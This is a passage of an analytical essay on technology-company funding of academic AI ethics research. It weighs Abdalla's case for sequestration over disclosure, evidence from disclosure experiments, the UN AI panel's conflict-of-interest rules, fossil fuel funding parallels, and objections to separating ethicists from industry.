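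Callender posted a link to the Grey Hoodie paper under the letter. He said the paper was "already dated" and had a "super small" dataset, but praised its title. He did not credit it with the idea for the letter.

### The UN's AI panel

The brothers had worried about academics who advise governments. In August 2025 the United Nations (UN) General Assembly set up a body of such advisers, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose 40 members assess the evidence on AI's opportunities and risks. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members to keep doing so. As written, this requirement is broader than any of the author rules above, but the resolution does not require anyone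 to publish the disclosures.

The UN cites this disclosure rule in its *FAQ* as a reason to expect impartial advice from the panel. Secretary-General António Guterres also told the members in a speech that conflict-of-interest safeguards underpinned their independence. Governments had left the details of those safeguards open. They could not agree on a full set of working principles and adopted a vague resolution instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

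In their critique, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) found that the panel's report contained no declarations of members' interests. The report named the panel's funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. The critics stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel. They wanted the panel to publish a full declaration for every member, and they disclosed that Dignum had sat on the UN body that recommended creating it.

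Other international bodies vary in how much they reveal. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database of its experts' declarations, as Tucker and colleagues noted, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual disclosures confidential and has a standing committee review them. The IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024) limits conflicts to current interests, so the professor's old grant and internship would not count there either.

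The dispute intensified on 25 September, when the journalist Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. He wrote that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. A rule that keeps disclosures private gives the public little reason to trust the panel, whether or not the ties biased anyone, because outsiders cannot tell whether members reported a tie or what the UN did about it.

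Abdalla's public record would only partly help with a case like this. If a member's institute had taken a donor's grant, the member's web page might name the donor. But a list of a researcher's own funders wouldn't show that the donor had put money into an AI company, so a reader would still have to find that out separately.

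## Why did Abdalla think disclosure was not enough, and what did he propose instead?

Abdalla thought that disclosing a conflict of interest leaves the conflict in place. A professor who reports a Google grant still has reason to avoid questions that Google's staff would not fund. He told the Future of Life Institute that disclosure is "just simply highlighting the fact that a problem exists". His example was FAccT, the conference on the social effects of AI. Its organisers disclose their sponsors, but he could not see how this would relieve the pressure that sponsorship puts on them. The sponsorship continued after his criticism, and the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* names DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon among the sponsors in 2022.

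Abdalla preferred sequestration, a term he and his brother took from Daniel Goldberg's 2019 article *The Shadows of Sunlight*. It means ending relationships between an industry and the professionals who study it wherever remotely feasible. On this view, disclosure leaves in place the financial relationships that cause the bias, so institutions should focus on ending them.

The September 2020 preprint does not contain this argument. By November, Abdalla was explaining sequestration in interviews, and the brothers included it in the published paper along with the separate code for AI ethics research. They had demanded financial independence from the start, so the revision mostly added reasons for it and a way to achieve it.

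### What experiments on disclosure have found

The best-known evidence that disclosure can backfire comes from an experiment with jars of coins. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gave some students a brief look at each jar from a distance and asked them to guess its value. Other students examined the jars closely and advised them. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, others if it was high. Advisers who profited from high guesses suggested $20.16 on average when their incentive was not disclosed and $24.16 when it was. The guessers discounted the advice after disclosure, but not by enough, and their average guess rose from $16.81 to $18.14. The experimenters thought advisers felt freer to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, and also exaggerated to offset the discount they expected.

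Later results are more mixed. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same team again found that disclosure could backfire, but it worked better when people saw biased and unbiased advice side by side. That helps Abdalla's case, since readers can only make such a comparison if some researchers are independent. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it tended to avoid it. Professors can also turn down a grant, so a public record might deter some from taking company money. Deterrence is a better argument for the brothers' disclosure proposal than the one they gave.

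Professional readers can react strongly to a disclosure. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when the summary named an industry funder as when it named the National Institutes of Health. The doctors marked down even rigorous industry-funded trials, which is unfair to company-funded researchers who do good work.

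These experiments test whether advisers exaggerate and whether readers adjust. Abdalla was more worried that money changes which questions researchers ask. Readers cannot adjust for a study that nobody proposed because no company would have paid for it, so his claim that disclosure is not enough to address this problem is sound almost by definition. But the experiments do not show that disclosure is useless, and they do not estimate how much better sequestration would be.

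### Why researchers cannot fix it alone

Abdalla did not want to leave the matter to individual conscience. He explained why to the Future of Life Institute with a deliberate caricature, in which the companies are evil and the researchers who refuse their money are good. Universities hire and promote people who bring in grants, so the good researchers lose jobs to people who don't mind taking the money. Those hired are less likely to challenge the companies, and the views of those who refused die out, so a good researcher who foresees this should take the money.

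Universities face the same difficulty. Abdalla told Williams that "whoever acts first is most likely to get harmed", because the first university to give up company grants loses the money while its rivals keep theirs. Universities might therefore keep taking the grants as long as others do, even if they would all prefer that none did.

The argument about individuals is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case. If grants gradually change what researchers ask, they will also change what good researchers ask when they accept grants to stay in the field. Refusing the money does not always end a career either, since his survey found no company grant for 14 of the 33 AI ethics professors whose funding he could trace. But leading universities had already hired all 14, and the survey could not count the people his argument is about, those who refused the money and never got a post.

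### A separate department for AI ethics

His most drastic proposal was to move AI ethics out of computer science. In the interview he described a department whose members could have no relationship with the companies, while computer scientists working on technical problems could still take company grants. In the published paper, Abdalla and Abdalla more cautiously asked academics to consider a stricter code for AI ethics research, separate from the computer science department.

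Neither version specifies whether past ties would count. If they did, only one of the 33 AI ethics professors with a traceable history would qualify, and Abdalla's internship at Google would disqualify him. If only current ties counted, a university could find staff easily, but many of them would have had the early exposure to the companies' way of thinking that worried him.

Abdalla's model was bioethics, which he said no longer shares a department with biology or medicine. When the interviewer asked what else AI ethics could learn from it, he admitted that he was no expert and knew the field only through its dealings with the tobacco industry. Bioethics is a poor example of sequestration, because many of its centres belong to medical schools and its separate identity did not keep industry money out. Carl Elliott, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, described in *Pharma Buys a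 Conscience* (2001) how drug companies were funding bioethics centres and hiring bioethicists as consultants. A drug company's foundation had given one centre money for a "Research Integrity Project".

So the funding rule would have to protect the ethicists from donors' influence, whichever department they were in. Without such a rule, a small new department might be easier to influence than a large old one, because a single donor could supply much of its budget.

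The brothers also wanted computer scientists to "actively court antagonistic thinkers". Abdalla said this meant looking for people who would disagree with the department, not just candidates who list AI fairness on their CVs. This would take few resources, but it is easy to fake, as Google's executives showed when they invited a token critic to their antitrust conference. It could also bring in people the brothers did not have in mind. If Victor Kumar is right that most of the AI ethics literature is already hostile to AI, the antagonistic thinkers a department lacks may be people who defend the companies.

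### Who should receive the companies' money?

The brothers asked universities to publish documents stating whether Big Tech may fund researchers directly. Each university would also have to state whether the answer depends on the research area, and whether the university or its departments decide. The brothers thought that allowing this funding lets companies dictate what public institutions study, though that may be appropriate for some technical problems. Abdalla expected universities to think harder if they had to take a public position and defend it.

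None of the four universities in his survey appears to have published a position of this kind on technology companies in general. But three of them, Berkeley, MIT and Stanford, have refused money from one of his 14 companies. They imposed moratoriums on funding from Huawei in 2019, according to *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?*, a draft paper by Callender, one of the two philosophers behind the open letter. The universities acted mainly for national security reasons, fearing that joint work would help the Chinese government catch up in strategic technology. The moratoriums show that a university can turn down a large technology company, though not that it would do so to protect research on AI's social effects.

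As an alternative to a ban, the brothers suggested that companies could give money only to departments or national funding bodies, which would then choose the projects. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) already had a similar arrangement, having jointly put $20 million into research on fairness in AI, with the NSF choosing the winners. The brothers cited this programme in the preprint as one of the companies' attempts to look responsible, and it may also have served that purpose. An intermediary stops a company from picking its favourite professors, but the company still gets the credit and can decline to renew its funding.

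Abdalla went further with Williams and proposed a central body to manage industry funding for elite universities. If all of them took company money only through this body, none would suffer for acting first, and no company could punish a single university for its research. He did not say who would run the body or how it would divide the money. Companies might also decline to pay into a fund they could not control, and instead spend the money on their own laboratories or on universities outside the scheme. He expected resistance from senior computer scientists with industry ties, and said, "Can it be done? Yes. Will it be done? I'm not an optimist."

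Reforming conferences might be easier. A researcher looked up the sponsors of 25 leading computer science conferences from 2019 to 2021 for *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* (2022), a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Six of the ten most frequent sponsors were Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and its sister company DeepMind. A company that gave at least $50,000 to one 2021 conference received 34 benefits in return. The researcher thought it unrealistic to expect academics to refuse all such money and called for higher standards and more openness about sponsorship.

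Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, objected in a comment that the post offered no evidence that companies controlled the research agenda. At the conferences he had worked with, registration fees covered all the core costs. Company money paid for extras such as student travel grants, which organisers could cut if they had to. This weakens Abdalla's account of organisers who are afraid to offend sponsors because they provide half the budget. If FAccT's finances are similar, it could also refuse company money and still take place, although some students might not be able to afford the trip.

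### What happened when universities restricted fossil fuel money

Universities have argued for longer about funding from oil and gas companies, and critics of that funding reason much as Abdalla does. Fossil Free Research's *Open Letter*, which more than 800 academics have signed, accepts that many colleagues with fossil fuel grants try to do honest work. But it calls for a ban on such funding for climate research because the signatories think the risk of skewed results is systemic.

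Researchers who study fossil fuel funding have one kind of evidence that Abdalla lacked. *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers* analysed more than a million sentences and found that reports from fossil-funded centres were more favourable to natural gas than to renewables. The companies may have chosen centres that already favoured gas, so the finding does not prove that the money changed anyone's views. There is also little research on the subject. Northeastern University's *University funding from fossil fuels slowing switch to green energy* describes a 2024 review that searched thousands of articles on industry funding and found only a handful about oil and gas companies.

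Few universities have written rules that mention the fossil fuel industry. Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens (2026), in *A tale of two discourses*, compared 50 news articles with 39 policy documents from 32 British and American institutions. Only three of the documents named the industry, according to a summary of the study in *A Billion Little Lies* (2026), by the campaign group CAAD. Most dealt with administrative procedure. A university could therefore publish the sort of document the brothers wanted without answering the question they wanted it to answer.

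Abdalla's own university has a more specific policy at department level. Under the University of Toronto School of the Environment's *Guidelines on Fossil Fuel Funding*, the school refuses fossil fuel companies' donations for buildings, scholarships and seminars. But individual professors may still accept research money from those companies, as the National Observer (2024) reported. The brothers' proposed documents were supposed to address this direct funding of researchers.

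Princeton went further in 2022, when it pledged to refuse money from 90 fossil fuel companies. Ceccon and colleagues count this as an early success for the campaign, but Princeton later reversed the policy, according to EHN's *The University of Toronto’s environment school severs all financial ties*. A reversal by one of the richest universities in the world suggests that Abdalla was right to doubt that institutions would keep refusing industry money on their own. Like Abdalla, Ceccon and colleagues recommend common policies across institutions, and they would extend these policies to philanthropies whose wealth comes from the fossil fuel industry. A rule covering only the 14 technology companies would miss Eric Schmidt's private foundation, one of the brothers' main examples.

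### Objections to separation

Academic freedom has been the main argument against such bans. Harvard's schools of public health and medicine stopped taking tobacco money in 2002 and 2004, but a council of the University of California's faculty senate rejected a ban by 43 votes to 4 in 2007, arguing that it would threaten professors' freedom to do research. Callender replies that this freedom protects academics from interference and does not entitle them to any particular funder's money. Universities already limit research through ethics boards, conflict-of-interest offices and rules on classified work. He also argues that academics cannot consistently use their freedom to defend taking money from companies trying to undermine free inquiry.

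That last argument works best against tobacco and oil companies that deliberately misled the public. Callender says in a footnote that the technology industry has used similar tactics, but he does not argue the point, and the Abdalla brothers did not accuse the companies in general of intending to distort research. Anyone who wants to ban Big Tech's money on the Abdallas' grounds has the harder task of showing that well-meant funding does enough harm to justify a ban.

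Some academics trust peer review to catch biased work, but the brothers answered that industry money biased research in medicine and public health despite peer review. Callender's explanation is that industry-funded studies more often favour the funder yet score about as well as others on the usual measures of quality, so reviewers have nothing to object to. Each of the Council for Tobacco Research's studies of other possible causes of disease, such as radon, could be sound while the programme as a whole drew attention away from cigarettes. Telling reviewers about authors' conflicts may not help either. In a trial that John and colleagues published in 2019, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* disclosed conflicts to a random half of its reviewers, and the two groups gave papers nearly identical scores.

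Abdalla said people often objected that researchers know who pays them and can allow for it, and that some people inside the companies criticise their employers' technology. He replied that research in other fields does not support the idea that people can correct for their own bias. Google did not accept that idea either when it dismissed a watchdog's report because Oracle funded the watchdog. He also pointed out that a company can afford to fund a few internal critics as long as it limits their number. He never claimed that company money always silences people, so the existence of these critics does not refute his argument.

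A more practical worry is that researchers who cut their ties will lose access to the systems they want to study. The brothers proposed legislation to give academics without company ties a right of access. The European Union has since passed a law of this type for social networks and search engines, the Digital Services Act. It requires the largest platforms to give approved researchers data for studying certain risks to society. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. The law does not give researchers a general right to inspect AI models, so those who study them may still need the developer's help.

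Separation might also cut ethicists off from people who understand the technology. Abdalla had no solution to this. In the interview, he wondered whether governments would have to rely on economists and moral philosophers because "every computer scientist is sort of corrupted". A separate code would isolate ethicists less than a separate department, since they could still work beside computer scientists while following stricter rules about money.

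All these proposals need someone else to pay. Abdalla hoped that governments would tax the companies properly and spend more on research. In 2022, a commenter under the Princeton post asked whether politicians would be better funders than companies, and Dietterich answered that the NSF was "fairly well insulated from political influences". Since then, the NSF and other US agencies have used keyword lists to pick out grants to cancel, according to court documents reviewed by Spitalniak (2026) in *Inside the federal keyword lists that canceled billions in research funding*. The Trump administration has also steered research money towards its own interests, such as supposed links between gender dysphoria and violence, according to Quinn (2026) in *Vaccine Injuries, 5G Harms and More*. Knott (2026) reported in *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* that a pending rule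 would give political appointees still more power over grants, and that the White House can finalise it from mid-December.

Abdalla's account of how funders shape a field applies to governments as well as companies. An American ethicist who gave up Google's money today might have to avoid a different set of questions to win a federal grant. Having several independent funders would protect her better than switching from one dominant funder to another. The central body Abdalla proposed could be one of those funders if neither companies nor ministers chose the projects.
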